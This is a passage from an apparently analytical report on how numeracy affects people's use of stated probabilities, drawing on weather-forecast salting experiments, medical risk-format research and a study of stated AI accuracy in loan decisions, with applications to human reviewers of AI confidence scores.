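That saving of $35 is slightly more than the $32 for the whole sample. It narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), which Grounds took to suggest that people may need some minimum numeracy to benefit. A simpler reading is that low scorers benefited as much as everyone else, but the sample had too few of them to be sure. The result is compatible with a saving of up to about $70 a night, but barely compatible with a loss.

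So the second claim holds, at least for this task, and may be too cautious. In the third study, the probability seems to have raised the average performance of low and high scorers by a similar amount, without changing the gap between them, though some individuals may have done worse. A low scorer could have answered both the coin question and a lottery question correctly, so the results may not apply to people who can't read a percentage at all.

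People with little formal education may have gained the most. Among the 59 participants in the third study with a high school diploma or less, the average expected cost was $1,115 with the temperature alone and $1,034 with the probability. But this group is small, and the results for education overall were inconsistent across studies. More educated people made worse decisions with probabilities in the first study and better ones in the third.

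### When 20% sounds like "no"

When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, the right decision was to salt, but seeing the probability made people slightly less likely to do so. People who saw only the temperature failed to salt on about 60% of those nights. In each of the three studies, the failure rate was six percentage points higher among people who saw the probability.

People probably read a "20% chance of freezing" as "it won't freeze", which resembles reading any confidence above 50% as "yes". Probabilities still improved decisions overall, because people salted the roads more often on the colder nights and less often when salting wasn't worthwhile. In the third study, needless salting fell from 21% to 15% of the nights below the threshold.

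This mistake also provides the best evidence that numeracy helps people use the probability itself. In the third study, more numerate people made the mistake less often if they saw a probability, with or without advice. Among people who saw no probability, numeracy made no detectable difference to how often they made it. But the first study found no such pattern, and the students showed only a weak one.

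Cognitive reflection had a different effect. Among students who saw the probability, those who did better on the bat-and-ball test salted more often just above the threshold, where salting was the right choice, but also below it, where it was wasteful. Their decisions were more cautious but no better on average. If reviewers behave the same way, the more reflective ones may check more of an AI's answers without getting better at choosing which to check.

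Numeracy still predicted better decisions among these students after Grounds controlled for reflection, working memory (how much a person can keep in mind at once) and fluid intelligence. In the third study, numeracy and reflection correlated at 0.40 to 0.47 in three of the four groups but at −0.09 among the 195 people who saw the probability without advice. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so it may come from an error in the data or the table. If the data are wrong, the study didn't properly control for reflection in that group.

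Working memory did not predict decisions in either study that measured it. But both studies had excluded people as inattentive if they did poorly on part of the memory test. Before this exclusion, working memory did predict decisions among the students. Grounds plausibly attributes that to motivation, but a real reviewer pool also includes people who aren't paying attention.

### Advice without a number

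An obvious solution for a pool of reviewers with mixed numeracy is to leave out the probability and tell them what to do. In the salting task, the advice followed the best possible policy every night, so anyone who obeyed it would have had an expected cost of about $930.

On nights with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, when the advice was to salt the roads, people who saw the advice without a probability ignored it about half the time (46% to 56%, depending on the study). Among students, advice alone barely reduced the expected cost, which was $1,096 a night compared with $1,100 for the temperature alone.

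Adding the probability to the advice lowered the students' cost to $1,021. It also lowered the cost in the third study, but by less, from $1,032 to $1,012. People who saw both the advice and the probability also salted more often on the 17% to 23% nights than people who saw only the probability. The combination had the lowest average cost in both studies that tested it, but the difference from the probability alone was too small to be sure of.

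Grounds thinks the probability makes the advice more believable. Someone who follows advice to salt at a 20% chance of frost will find on most mornings that it didn't freeze. The advice then looks wrong unless it came with the probability, which gave them reason to expect that outcome. Another experiment at the University of Washington tested this kind of "false alarm" directly, and the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* reports the result.

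An AI tool that labels some moles "check this one" would have the same problem. If missing a cancer is serious enough, the tool should flag many moles that turn out to be harmless, and reviewers who don't know this may conclude that it is unreliable.

Income also affected how people responded to advice. In the third study, people with higher incomes made worse decisions than people with lower incomes when they saw advice, with or without a probability. When participants saw both advice and a probability, income predicted their decisions more strongly than numeracy did. Grounds suggests that wealthier participants may have been reluctant to follow advice to spend money, but only one study measured income.

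The choice between a percentage and a frequency may matter less. According to Grounds, many experiments that favour frequencies such as "5 out of 100" asked people to compare several risks. Earlier weather experiments found that both formats helped equally when people based a decision on a single stated chance.

### Ranges with a stated probability

Forecasters can also give a range, called a predictive interval, such as "tonight's low: 36°F, with an 80% chance of between 32°F and 40°F". Unlike a stated probability of freezing, an interval leaves readers to work out the chance of the event they care about. In this example, the chance of a temperature below 32°F is 10% if the errors are symmetrical.

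People seem to benefit from forecast ranges. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, found in three experiments that people who saw ranges were better at spotting unreliable forecasts than people who saw a single value. They were also more decisive and expected a narrower range of outcomes. Their expectations were narrower because a single value gives no limits, so readers who see one have to imagine their own.

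*Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) describes two more experiments, which tested whether the benefit extended beyond college students. It did, regardless of education. People who saw ranges were better at identifying situations that called for precautions, but two misreadings persisted.

Some people read the range "32°F to 40°F" as the day's low and high, when it described how far off the forecast for a single temperature might be. Joslyn and her colleagues call this a deterministic construal error, because the reader turns a statement about uncertainty into a definite forecast.

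When the researchers asked separately about the chance of a temperature inside the range and the chance of one outside it, some people's answers added up to more than 100%, as answers of 80% and 40% would.

The first experiment also tested participants' numeracy and working memory, which only partly explained these errors. An organisation therefore couldn't prevent them just by choosing numerate reviewers.

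Changing the display worked better. When Grounds and colleagues removed the picture of the range and left only the text, nobody misread the range as a daily change. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli describe this as a general problem with pictures of uncertainty, because readers sometimes don't realise that the picture shows uncertainty. This complicates the theory that pictures mainly help less numerate people, since a picture can make a number easier to grasp but also easier to mistake for a different number.

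The same confusion could arise with AI output. A doctor who sees "5 to 7 mm" beside a mole might reasonably read the figures as its short and long diameters. The display would need to label them as the likely limits of one measurement.

Giving chances that add up to more than 100% seems to do less harm, since overestimating them was not consistently related to the quality of people's decisions. People can evidently use a range well without being able to answer a probability question about it, so a reviewer who fails a comprehension test might still use the AI's stated uncertainty well.

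Two ranges can also describe the same forecast but seem to differ in certainty. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3°F, "an 80% chance of 32°F to 40°F" and "a 50% chance of 34°F to 38°F" are equivalent. The first looks more certain to a reader who notices the percentage, and the second to one who notices the narrower range. To see that they are equivalent, a reader has to question that first impression, so cognitive reflection might help here, although it didn't in the salting task.

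### Can the public use probabilities?

Many people who issue forecasts doubt that stating a probability helps users. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, quotes a US Army general who told a meeting of atmospheric scientists, "We need less data and more decision-level information." Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues report that forecasters still rarely share reliable probabilities with outside users, partly because they worry about confusing those users.

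The doubt has a basis in psychology. People often treat small probabilities as zero, and they tend to gamble when every option involves a loss. Salting is a certain loss of $1,000 and not salting risks a larger one, so both tendencies can lead people not to salt when they should. Participants often made this mistake, and on nights near the threshold it was far more common than salting unnecessarily.

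But the objection holds only if people would do better without the probability. In the salting studies, people who saw only the temperature did worse, and advice without a number did not make up for the missing probability. In LeClerc's own experiments on weather and climate, non-experts also consistently made better decisions when they saw uncertainty estimates, although the best way to express them varied with the situation.

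The largest survey of the evidence, *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), reviewed 327 studies for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the US National Weather Service. The team adds new studies as they appear, and published a journal version in 2022 as *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*. The 2020 report also found that in nearly all the studies that compared simple probabilities with single-value forecasts, people given the probabilities made better decisions, showed more trust or understood more.

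Ripberger and colleagues are much less sure about mixed audiences. They sorted the research into five main topics, and how to communicate probabilities to a varied population was the least studied. They write that researchers know "relatively little" about how different types of people interpret different types of probability information. The shortage of studies is partly a result of their selection rules, which excluded research on how numeracy relates to risk perception. Even so, there is far more evidence that probabilities help on average than that they help everyone.

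The review also shows that people who misunderstand a probability may understand the percentage but not know what it refers to. In several surveys, a majority or a large minority couldn't say what "30% chance of rain" means. The usual correct answer is that it rains somewhere in the area on 30% of days like this one, but some people think it will rain 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. In a 2018 study, however, most people chose correctly when the right answer was that 30% of computer simulations predict rain. Reviewers may similarly understand the number in "confidence 72%" without knowing what it is 72% of.

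Some of the review's other findings bear on how an AI system should word its uncertainty:

- People tend to judge a forecast as more accurate when it contains a higher number. "70% chance of sun" seems more accurate than "30% chance of rain". This may add to the reassuring effect of "benign, 72%".
- General statements that all forecasts are uncertain can reduce trust, unlike specific probabilities. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" may have the same weakness.
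- People interpret probabilities in ways that suit their existing beliefs, particularly on political subjects, and more numerate people seem more prone to this. High numeracy could therefore be a disadvantage when a reviewer already has a strong opinion about the answer.

### What makes weather easier than AI review

Several features of the weather experiments probably made the probabilities easier to use than an AI's confidence would be.

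The probabilities were accurate. Forecasters produce them by running a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and can check them against the next day's weather. Fundel and colleagues describe the results as reliable. Anyone who took "20%" at face value in the salting task was right to do so, but it would be a mistake to do the same with a probability from an overconfident AI.

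Participants also saw the result of each of their 60 decisions, so they could learn how often a 20% chance comes true and that skipping the salt sometimes costs $6,000. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such quick feedback. The averages in the salting studies cover all 60 nights, so they don't show how well people used the probabilities before they had any feedback.

Weather is also familiar, and Ripberger and colleagues cite studies in which large majorities assumed that a forecast was uncertain even when it gave a single value. In the salting task, the temperature was also a clue, since a forecast of 32°F makes frost more likely than one of 37°F does. The word "benign" gives no such clue about how sure the system is. In this respect, AI review may gain more from a stated probability than weather forecasting does, because people who saw no probability in the salting task could still use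 the temperature.

Unlike reviewers, the participants also had no evidence of their own, such as a view of the sky or a measurement of the moisture on the road. A reviewer can examine the mole and form an opinion, then has to decide how much weight to give the AI's. The salting studies measured whether people took precautions at the right times, not whether they gave up wrong opinions and kept right ones.

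Finally, participants knew from the instructions that salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $6,000, and many still didn't salt at a 20% chance of freezing. Few hospitals give their reviewers comparable figures for a missed cancer and an unnecessary check, so a reviewer may understand "72%" and still have to guess whether it is high enough.

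## Experiments in medicine: risk formats and numeracy

In the salting task, people could act directly on "20% chance of freezing". Patients and doctors often have to combine several figures to work out a probability, such as how often a test catches a disease and how often it gives a false alarm. Developers often describe AI systems with the same two figures. Medical researchers have found a format that makes these problems much easier, although most people still get them wrong. They have also tested pictures, ratios, words and comparisons for stating a single probability, which is closer to the task of a reviewer who sees "72%" on the screen.

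### One problem in two formats

Suppose 1% of the people who take a test have a disease. The test flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and 9% of those who don't (its false positive rate). If the test flags someone, how likely are they to have the disease?

With percentages, the answer requires Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(disease | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%

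The alternative is to follow 1,000 people through the test.

1. Of the 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 990 don't.
2. The test flags 9 of the 10.
3. It also flags about 89 of the 990.
4. That makes 98 flagged people, of whom 9 have the disease: 9 / 98 ≈ 9%.

These counts are natural frequencies, like the counts of flagged moles in the earlier example of base-rate neglect. They are easier to use because they already include the base rate. Few people are sick, so there are only 9 true alarms, which the reader can compare directly with the 89 false ones. The original 90% and 9% are shares of two groups of very different sizes, so the reader has to adjust for the sizes before comparing the percentages. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* explains that, with counts, the reader only has to find the share of sick people among those who test positive.

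Readers do better when the numbers follow a single group from start to finish. Replacing "%" with "out of 100" is not enough. Given "90 out of 100 sick people and 9 out of 100 healthy people test positive," readers may calculate 90 / 99 = 91%, which is ten times too high. The wording makes the two groups the same size, which leaves out the base rate. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* also cites experiments in which people did no better when percentages described a group than when they described one person's chances.

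"Right in 72 out of 100 cases like this" is another way of writing 72%. It is not a natural frequency by this definition, so the research on natural frequencies gives little reason to expect it to work better than the percentage.

Counts also apply only to the population they describe. If 10% of a specialist clinic's patients have the disease, the same test flags 90 sick people and 81 healthy ones in every 1,000, so a flagged patient has a 53% chance of having the disease.

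### How much do counts help?

Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report the main result of a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs. On average, 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when they saw probabilities and 24% when they saw natural frequencies, so about three quarters still failed with the easier format.

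The experiments vary widely in their participants, formats and topics. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* gave medical students four problems, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* ran a similar experiment with managers. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* compared text with tree diagrams, which split a group into smaller groups branch by branch. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* used prenatal test results, and *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* set the problem in internet security.

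| Experiment | Correct with percentages or probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Tree study, text only | 6% | 42% |
| Tree study, tree diagram | 22% | 60% |
| Prenatal screening | almost none | almost 30% |
| Internet security | about 15% | about 15% |

In the internet security experiment, some people answered the open-ended question "what is the likelihood…" with "not likely" or "very likely". The researchers blame the question's wording for the lack of any benefit. If they are right, a display with good counts could still fail when the form next to it has a vague question.

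Weber and colleagues examined the errors people make when given counts. Many converted the counts back into probabilities and then had to solve the harder problem that the counts were meant to avoid. The researchers link this to the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar method when an easier one is available.

People also seem not to notice how much the format affects their understanding. In the prenatal experiment, people who saw percentages rated the information about as useful as people who saw counts did, even though almost no one in the percentage group could interpret it correctly. An organisation that asked its reviewers which format was more useful might learn very little about which one they interpret correctly.

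### Do numerate readers gain more?

These averages don't show whether more or less numerate people gain more from natural frequencies, but the format could widen the gap between them. Suppose half of a group is more numerate and half less. If only 4% of the group answers correctly with percentages, the two halves can differ by at most 8 points. If 24% answers correctly with natural frequencies, the gap can be much larger, for example 36% against 12%. Both halves would have improved, but accuracy would depend more on the reviewer's numeracy than it did with percentages.

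Some readers will have trouble even with simple counts. According to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design patient decision aids, a quarter of Americans in a national survey couldn't pick the largest risk from 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and 40% couldn't work out 1% of 1,000. The problem above starts with that kind of calculation, so advising reviewers to "think in counts" won't help these people unless the display shows the counts.

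### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of 316 articles published up to 2020, brings together most of what researchers know about other formats. Each article compared ways of presenting health probabilities to patients or other laypeople. Jessica Ancker, Brian Zikmund-Fisher and their colleagues published the results in several parts in 2025. They distinguished between whether people understood a number, how large or worrying it seemed, and what people did or planned to do.

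The team graded the evidence for each comparison as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient. A "strong" grade can be less impressive than it sounds, because two credible findings that agree can be enough, and one experiment can supply several findings.

### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, such as 100 figures with 28 coloured in. *Evidence-based risk communication*, an earlier systematic review, concluded that icon arrays and bar graphs improved patients' understanding. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that adding graphics to numbers makes it easier to calculate the difference between two risks.

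The evidence is weaker for single probabilities, such as an AI's stated confidence. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) rated most of the evidence on understanding as weak or insufficient. Exceptions included findings that people calculated better with a bar chart with printed numbers than with the chart or the numbers alone, and that they remembered a probability better when the icons were human figures rather than blocks.

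Icon arrays also change how large a risk seems. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a risk seems smaller in an array that shows both affected and unaffected people than it does as a number. It seems larger than it does as a number if the array shows only the affected people. Adding a full array to a number such as "4 in 100" makes no difference. A mole display that replaced "28% chance of cancer" with a full array might therefore make cancer seem less likely, but one that added the array and kept the number probably wouldn't.

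In *Too Worried to Judge*, people received information about breast cancer or high blood pressure as icons or natural frequencies. Less numerate people found it harder to understand in both formats. They were also more worried about breast cancer than numerate people when they saw icons (ratings of 5.8 against 4.8), but not when they saw natural frequencies. The difference between formats was only borderline significant (p = 0.051) and didn't appear for high blood pressure. If it is real, it complicates the prediction that pictures narrow the gap between more and less numerate readers, because a picture could improve understanding and still make their reactions differ more.

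### "1 in X" ratios and decimals

People tend to see "1 in 20" as a larger risk than "5%" or "5 in 100". Ancker and colleagues counted 16 findings that showed this effect and six that didn't, and graded the evidence as strong. Adding an icon array reduces the effect. Replacing a percentage with a frequency out of 100 seems not to change how large a risk looks.

Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) say in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that "1 in X" ratios are also harder to compare. A bigger X means a smaller risk, which is easy to get backwards. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily with frequencies out of 100 or 1,000 than with "1 in X". Keeping the same denominator also matters. Guidance for decision aids links low numeracy to denominator neglect, in which people react to the number of cases and ignore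 the size of the group.

A format that makes every risk seem larger could improve some decisions and spoil others. Suppose "1 in X" makes an AI's chance of error seem 50% larger, and a reviewer should check any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. An answer marked "wrong 1 time in 12" has about an 8% chance of being wrong, but the reviewer would treat it as 12.5% and check needlessly. They should check an answer marked "wrong 1 time in 4" whether or not the format exaggerates the risk. The reviewer would become more cautious but no better at choosing which answers to check, like the more reflective students in the salting task.

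Extra decimal places, which software produces by default, are another minor problem. Individual experiments in the review found that people remembered whole-number percentages best and trusted a percentage less when it had more than one decimal place. A figure like "72.38%" also implies a precision that few calibration checks could support.

### Verbal labels

Calling a side effect "common" may not be easier for less numerate patients to understand than a percentage, because readers and writers disagree about what such words mean. In European guidance on medicines, "common" means a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, but patients consistently take it to mean more. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials and found that the usual labels led people to overestimate how likely side effects were.

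Most of this research concerns small risks, so it may not apply to an AI that labels an answer "probably correct". However, one experiment in the Making Numbers Meaningful review found that, compared with numbers, words made low probabilities seem higher and high probabilities seem lower. Verbal labels could therefore make it harder for reviewers to distinguish answers that are safe to accept from those that aren't.

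Giving a number along with the word seems to solve much of the problem. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people on a scheme that gives each probability word a fixed numerical range. People stayed closer to the scheme, and distinguished better between low and high probabilities, when they saw numbers or words with numbers than when they saw words alone. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, risk estimates were higher and less accurate with words alone than with words and numbers together.

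The difference in the cancer study remained after the researchers controlled for individual differences, but the format may still have worked better for some people than for others. Controlling for numeracy shows whether a format matters on average. To find out whether its effect depends on numeracy, researchers have to test the interaction between the two.

### Analogies and comparisons

A doctor might explain false positives by comparing a screening test to a smoke alarm that also goes off when someone burns toast. Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found that the benefit of such analogies depended on both the reader's numeracy and the difficulty of the problem. This makes sense, because readers who already understand the problem don't need an analogy, and those who can't follow the step it illustrates get little from it. Analogies may therefore help less numerate readers with easy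 problems and more numerate readers with hard ones.

A simpler kind of comparison sets one risk beside another, such as the chance of a disease beside the chance of a car accident. In general, Ancker and colleagues found, this doesn't change how large the first risk seems. But it may help some people respond differently to different levels of risk, an ability the review calls *discrimination*. A handful of studies in the review measured discrimination, and three of them found or suggested a difference by numeracy:

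| Study | What the researchers added | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues | Chances of other events | Better for less numerate readers only |
| Keller and Siegrist | A number line with the average person's risk marked | Better for more numerate readers only |
| Hess and colleagues | A second icon array with the average person's risk | No better overall, perhaps worse for less numerate readers |
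| Pighin and colleagues | A verbal interpretation of the number | Better overall |

Keller and Siegrist's number line used a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the risk by the same amount, and that may be why only numerate readers benefited. Together, these results suggest that less numerate people are helped by additions that tell them what a number means and can be confused by additions that give them more data to interpret. This fits the theory that people base decisions on the gist of a number, but it is only a guess because there is just one experiment of each kind.

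### How good is the evidence that numeracy matters?

Making Numbers Meaningful can't show which formats suit which readers. Ancker and colleagues didn't analyse the studies by numeracy, because too few studies were comparable and the studies measured numeracy in too many ways. Schapira (2025), in *Reflecting on the Universal Meaning of Numbers in Health and Risk Communication*, adds that researchers had reported participants' characteristics too inconsistently for the review to analyse the influence of those characteristics.

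The largest synthesis in this field offers strong evidence for several average effects but no graded conclusion on whether they vary with numeracy. Ripberger and colleagues found the same gap in weather research. Advice often goes further than the evidence. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, suggest that the best format may depend on the reader's numeracy. This is plausible, and the experiments by Keller and colleagues support it, but nobody could use it to decide which format to give each reviewer.

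Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude instead that no format is best for every purpose. A designer has to decide whether people should remember a number, calculate with it or act on it, and then choose a format that suits that purpose. For AI review, the relevant purpose is discrimination, because a reviewer has to treat 72% differently from 98%. Researchers have seldom studied discrimination. Part 2 of the review on single probabilities contains 282 findings on how large or worrying a risk seems and 14 on discrimination, none of which compares one numerical format with another.

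### Understanding and decisions

Understanding a risk better doesn't always lead to a better decision, and evidence of better decisions is harder to find. The review has 67 findings on decisions and intentions, most of them based on what people said they did or would do. "1 in X" ratios, verbal labels and anecdotes about individual patients all affected intentions, as did the choice between "90% survive" and "10% die". These formats push people in a particular direction, so whether they improve a decision depends on whether people were too cautious or too relaxed beforehand.

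Results on whether pictures change what people intend or do are inconsistent. Four of six findings showed no difference between numbers and graphics. In the fifth, people reported more condom use after seeing the risk of disease as an icon array, and in the sixth, they were more willing to have surgery when the format included visuals. Pictures can evidently affect behaviour in some situations, but the review could not determine which.

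*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two randomised trials with biomedical students and consumers. Neither the number format nor the use of positive or negative wording affected how well participants understood summaries of medical research.

Graphics may sometimes save time without improving choices. In the smaller of the two gambling studies in *Revisiting the Open Sampling format*, people took 7 seconds to choose with the graphic and 14 with the written description, and chose about equally well. In the larger study, the effect of the format varied with numeracy, and the graphic seems to have reduced the advantage of more numerate people. Since the graphic didn't improve choices on average, the gap probably narrowed partly because more numerate people chose slightly worse with it. The time saved might still be worth it for busy reviewers.

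### Training the readers

An organisation could try to improve its reviewers' numeracy instead of changing its display. In *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) tried to raise people's numeracy and then examined their judgments, which few experiments have done. They randomly assigned 851 online workers to numeracy training, memory training or no training. The numeracy groups estimated sums or differences, using either numerals or clouds of dots, in six sessions of 20 to 30 minutes over one to two weeks.

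After two to three hours of practice, the numeracy groups did better than the memory group on a seven-question test that included the coin-toss problem. They did not do better on ordinary arithmetic, although an earlier study had found that improvement. They also gave more consistent estimates of risk. To be consistent, for example, a person must rate the chance that someone will steal from them this year at least as high as the chance that someone will break into their home and steal from them. Statistically, the gain in numeracy accounted for the gain in consistency.

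This is useful evidence that numeracy affects judgment rather than merely accompanying it. Its practical value is less clear. Only 411 people (48%) completed the study, although dropout was similar across the trained groups. Participants took the final test straight after their last session, so we don't know whether the gain lasted. The researchers gave participants the bet and exam-score problems that Peters had used earlier, but the improvement they emphasise is in consistency, and consistent estimates can still be wrong.

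Chesney and colleagues also describe a nine-week study of psychology students on a compulsory statistics course. An intervention designed to make the course feel less threatening raised students' numeracy scores and affected their financial and health outcomes. This comes closer to showing an effect on real decisions, but the students were also taking a full statistics course, which few employers would provide.

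Numeracy training often fails to transfer to new problems. Chesney and colleagues note that it can fail to transfer even from one type of arithmetic problem to another. Reyna and Brainerd conclude that teaching the gist of numbers transfers better and lasts longer than teaching procedures, as their own theory predicts. For people who review AI output, that would mean learning what a 28% chance of error implies about whether to check, and spending less time on percentages in general.

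Brief instructions take less effort to provide but can make some tasks harder. Mühlbauer and colleagues added a note on how to read a table of drug risks. According to the Making Numbers Meaningful review, the note appears to have helped people find differences between risks but made them worse at finding individual risks.

### From textbook problems to a stream of AI scores

There is good reason to doubt that the benefits of natural frequencies would carry over to reviewers. Someone solving a diagnostic problem in an experiment has one question, complete information and several minutes, while a reviewer may have hundreds of scores to get through.

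Time is one obstacle. With a frequency tree, the best format in the tree study, people took a median of 2 minutes 56 seconds per problem. At that speed, 200 cases would take almost ten hours, not counting the time needed to examine the moles.

Natural frequencies help people work out a probability, but a calibrated confidence score already gives them one. A reviewer who sees "benign, 72%" only has to decide whether 72% is high enough. Natural frequencies can't help much with that decision, whatever the reviewer's numeracy.

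They are more useful when an AI system only flags cases and its developer reports how many cancers it catches and how often it gives false alarms. A reviewer who neglects the base rate could then misjudge every flagged case. The organisation can calculate the chance of cancer in a flagged case once, for its own patients, and display the result: "Of 98 cases flagged like this one, 9 are cancer." The reviewer then doesn't need Bayes' theorem or three minutes to work it out.

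The findings on "1 in X" ratios and verbal labels may transfer more easily, since they come from people reading one probability at a time. But these were laypeople considering risks to their own health, usually with no second opinion to weigh. Making Numbers Meaningful excluded studies of professionals, whose numeracy has to be considered separately. The participants also weren't deciding whether to overrule a machine. Researchers have to test such decisions directly, as some have done by putting frequencies on the skin-cancer display or explaining an AI's accuracy with analogies.

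## Experiments that varied the AI's uncertainty display and measured numeracy

Being told that an AI is "75% accurate" may mean little to someone who struggles with percentages. Analogies help some people understand medical risks, so He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested whether explaining an AI's accuracy with analogies also helps people use it.

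### Explaining accuracy with an analogy

The researchers recruited 316 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and asked them to approve or reject ten loan applications. They excluded 35 people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, leaving 281 for analysis. Each application listed twelve facts, such as the applicant's income and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned £1.50, plus 10 pence for each correct final answer.

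One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third group read the accuracy figure and an analogy that compared the AI to five-day weather forecasts, the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications.

| What people saw | People | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
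| Recommendation and "75% accurate" | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, "75% accurate" and an analogy | 102 | 48% |

Stating the accuracy did not detectably change how often people agreed with the AI, switched to its answer or got the answer right. The analogies seem to have made people less accurate (p = 0.003 for the comparison of all three groups). Every group scored well below the 70% they would have scored by copying the AI.

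Numeracy made little difference either. He and colleagues measured it with a subjective numeracy scale because people find tests stressful.

| Self-rated numeracy | Agreed with the AI | Switched after disagreeing | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 69% | 39% | 50% |
| Middle half | 69% | 44% | 52% |
| Lowest quarter | 71% | 41% | 55% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. People in the highest quarter trusted the AI somewhat more than those in the lowest (3.25 against 2.84 out of 5), but they did not agree with it more often.

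### Did people overrate themselves?

He and colleagues argue that people understood the 75% figure well enough but thought they could do better. In a pilot study, 20 people working without the AI got only 43% of the answers right, which suggests that people who expected to beat 75% greatly overestimated themselves.

This would explain why a clearer number didn't help. A reviewer has to compare the AI's accuracy with their own, and the display showed only the AI's. An earlier experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues, in which people predicted the outcomes of speed dates, is consistent with this. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, and stating 90% or 95% raised agreement only from about 75% to 80%. People relied on the AI more after they saw its score alongside their own halfway through the experiment.

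He and colleagues suggest that people who rated their numeracy highly relied less on the AI because they were overconfident. But the loan study didn't ask participants how accurate they thought they were, so this explanation remains a guess. The table also gives it little support, since agreement differed by only two percentage points and the middle group switched most.

The explanation for the analogies' effect is weaker still. He and colleagues think that comparing the AI to a weather forecast reminded people that it could be wrong, so they relied on it less. If people in the analogy group had agreed with the AI less often on every kind of case, they would have lost correct answers on the seven applications where it was right and gained some on the three where it was wrong. Agreement would have needed to fall by about 17 points for accuracy to fall by 7, and the study found no significant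 fall in agreement. The analogies may have changed which recommendations people accepted, but the reason is unknown.

Participants' comments show that an analogy for "75%" can mislead people who associate a different figure with the familiar thing it refers to. One person distrusted weather forecasts and so distrusted the AI. Another thought French trains were highly efficient and found the comparison unconvincing. Of the 102 people who saw an analogy, 57 criticized it, and 14 of those 57 said the percentage was already clear enough.

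People who knew the subject of their analogy well rated their understanding of the AI at about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.9 to 3.0 among people who knew little about the subject. The two groups didn't rely on the AI any differently. Nobody tested their understanding, so those who gave higher ratings may not have understood the AI any better.

### What a study of 102 people can miss

He and colleagues had expected analogies to help less numerate people most. They tested this by correlating numeracy with several measures of reliance among the 102 people who saw an analogy. The correlation was −0.02 for agreement and 0.07 for switching, so they found no support for their prediction.

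A sample of this size would miss many correlations that matter. The usual calculation converts a correlation r into a quantity z, whose margin of error depends only on the number of people, n:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold, the true z has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With 102 people, the standard error is 1 / √99, or 0.10, so z must be at least 0.28. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. The chance of detecting other correlations is:

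| True correlation | Chance of detection at the 5% threshold | Chance at the study's stricter 1.25% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 72% |

The Berlin Numeracy Test correlates at only about 0.3 with people's understanding of everyday risks. Its correlation with reliance on an AI is probably lower, because reliance also depends on things like workload and confidence in one's own judgement. A true correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 is plausible, and this study had at best an even chance of detecting it.

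Such a correlation could still matter. Final accuracy in the loan study had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If numeracy and accuracy are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.2 means a gap of about 7 points between the most and least numerate quarters of participants. This gap is as large as the difference between the people who saw an analogy and those who saw only the percentage.

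The margins of error support the same conclusion. The data are compatible with a correlation between numeracy and switching anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.26. For accuracy, the range is about −0.27 to 0.11, which makes a large advantage for more numerate people unlikely but does not rule out a large disadvantage. The results for each analogy are much less informative because each comes from only 31 to 36 people, enough to reliably detect only correlations above about 0.45.

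### A null correlation doesn't mean a format works equally for everyone

Even a precise correlation of zero wouldn't have settled the matter. The correlation shows whether more and less numerate people behaved differently *with* the analogy. To learn whether the analogy affected them differently, we also need to know how they behaved without it. This invented example gives the share of correct answers in two equally large groups:

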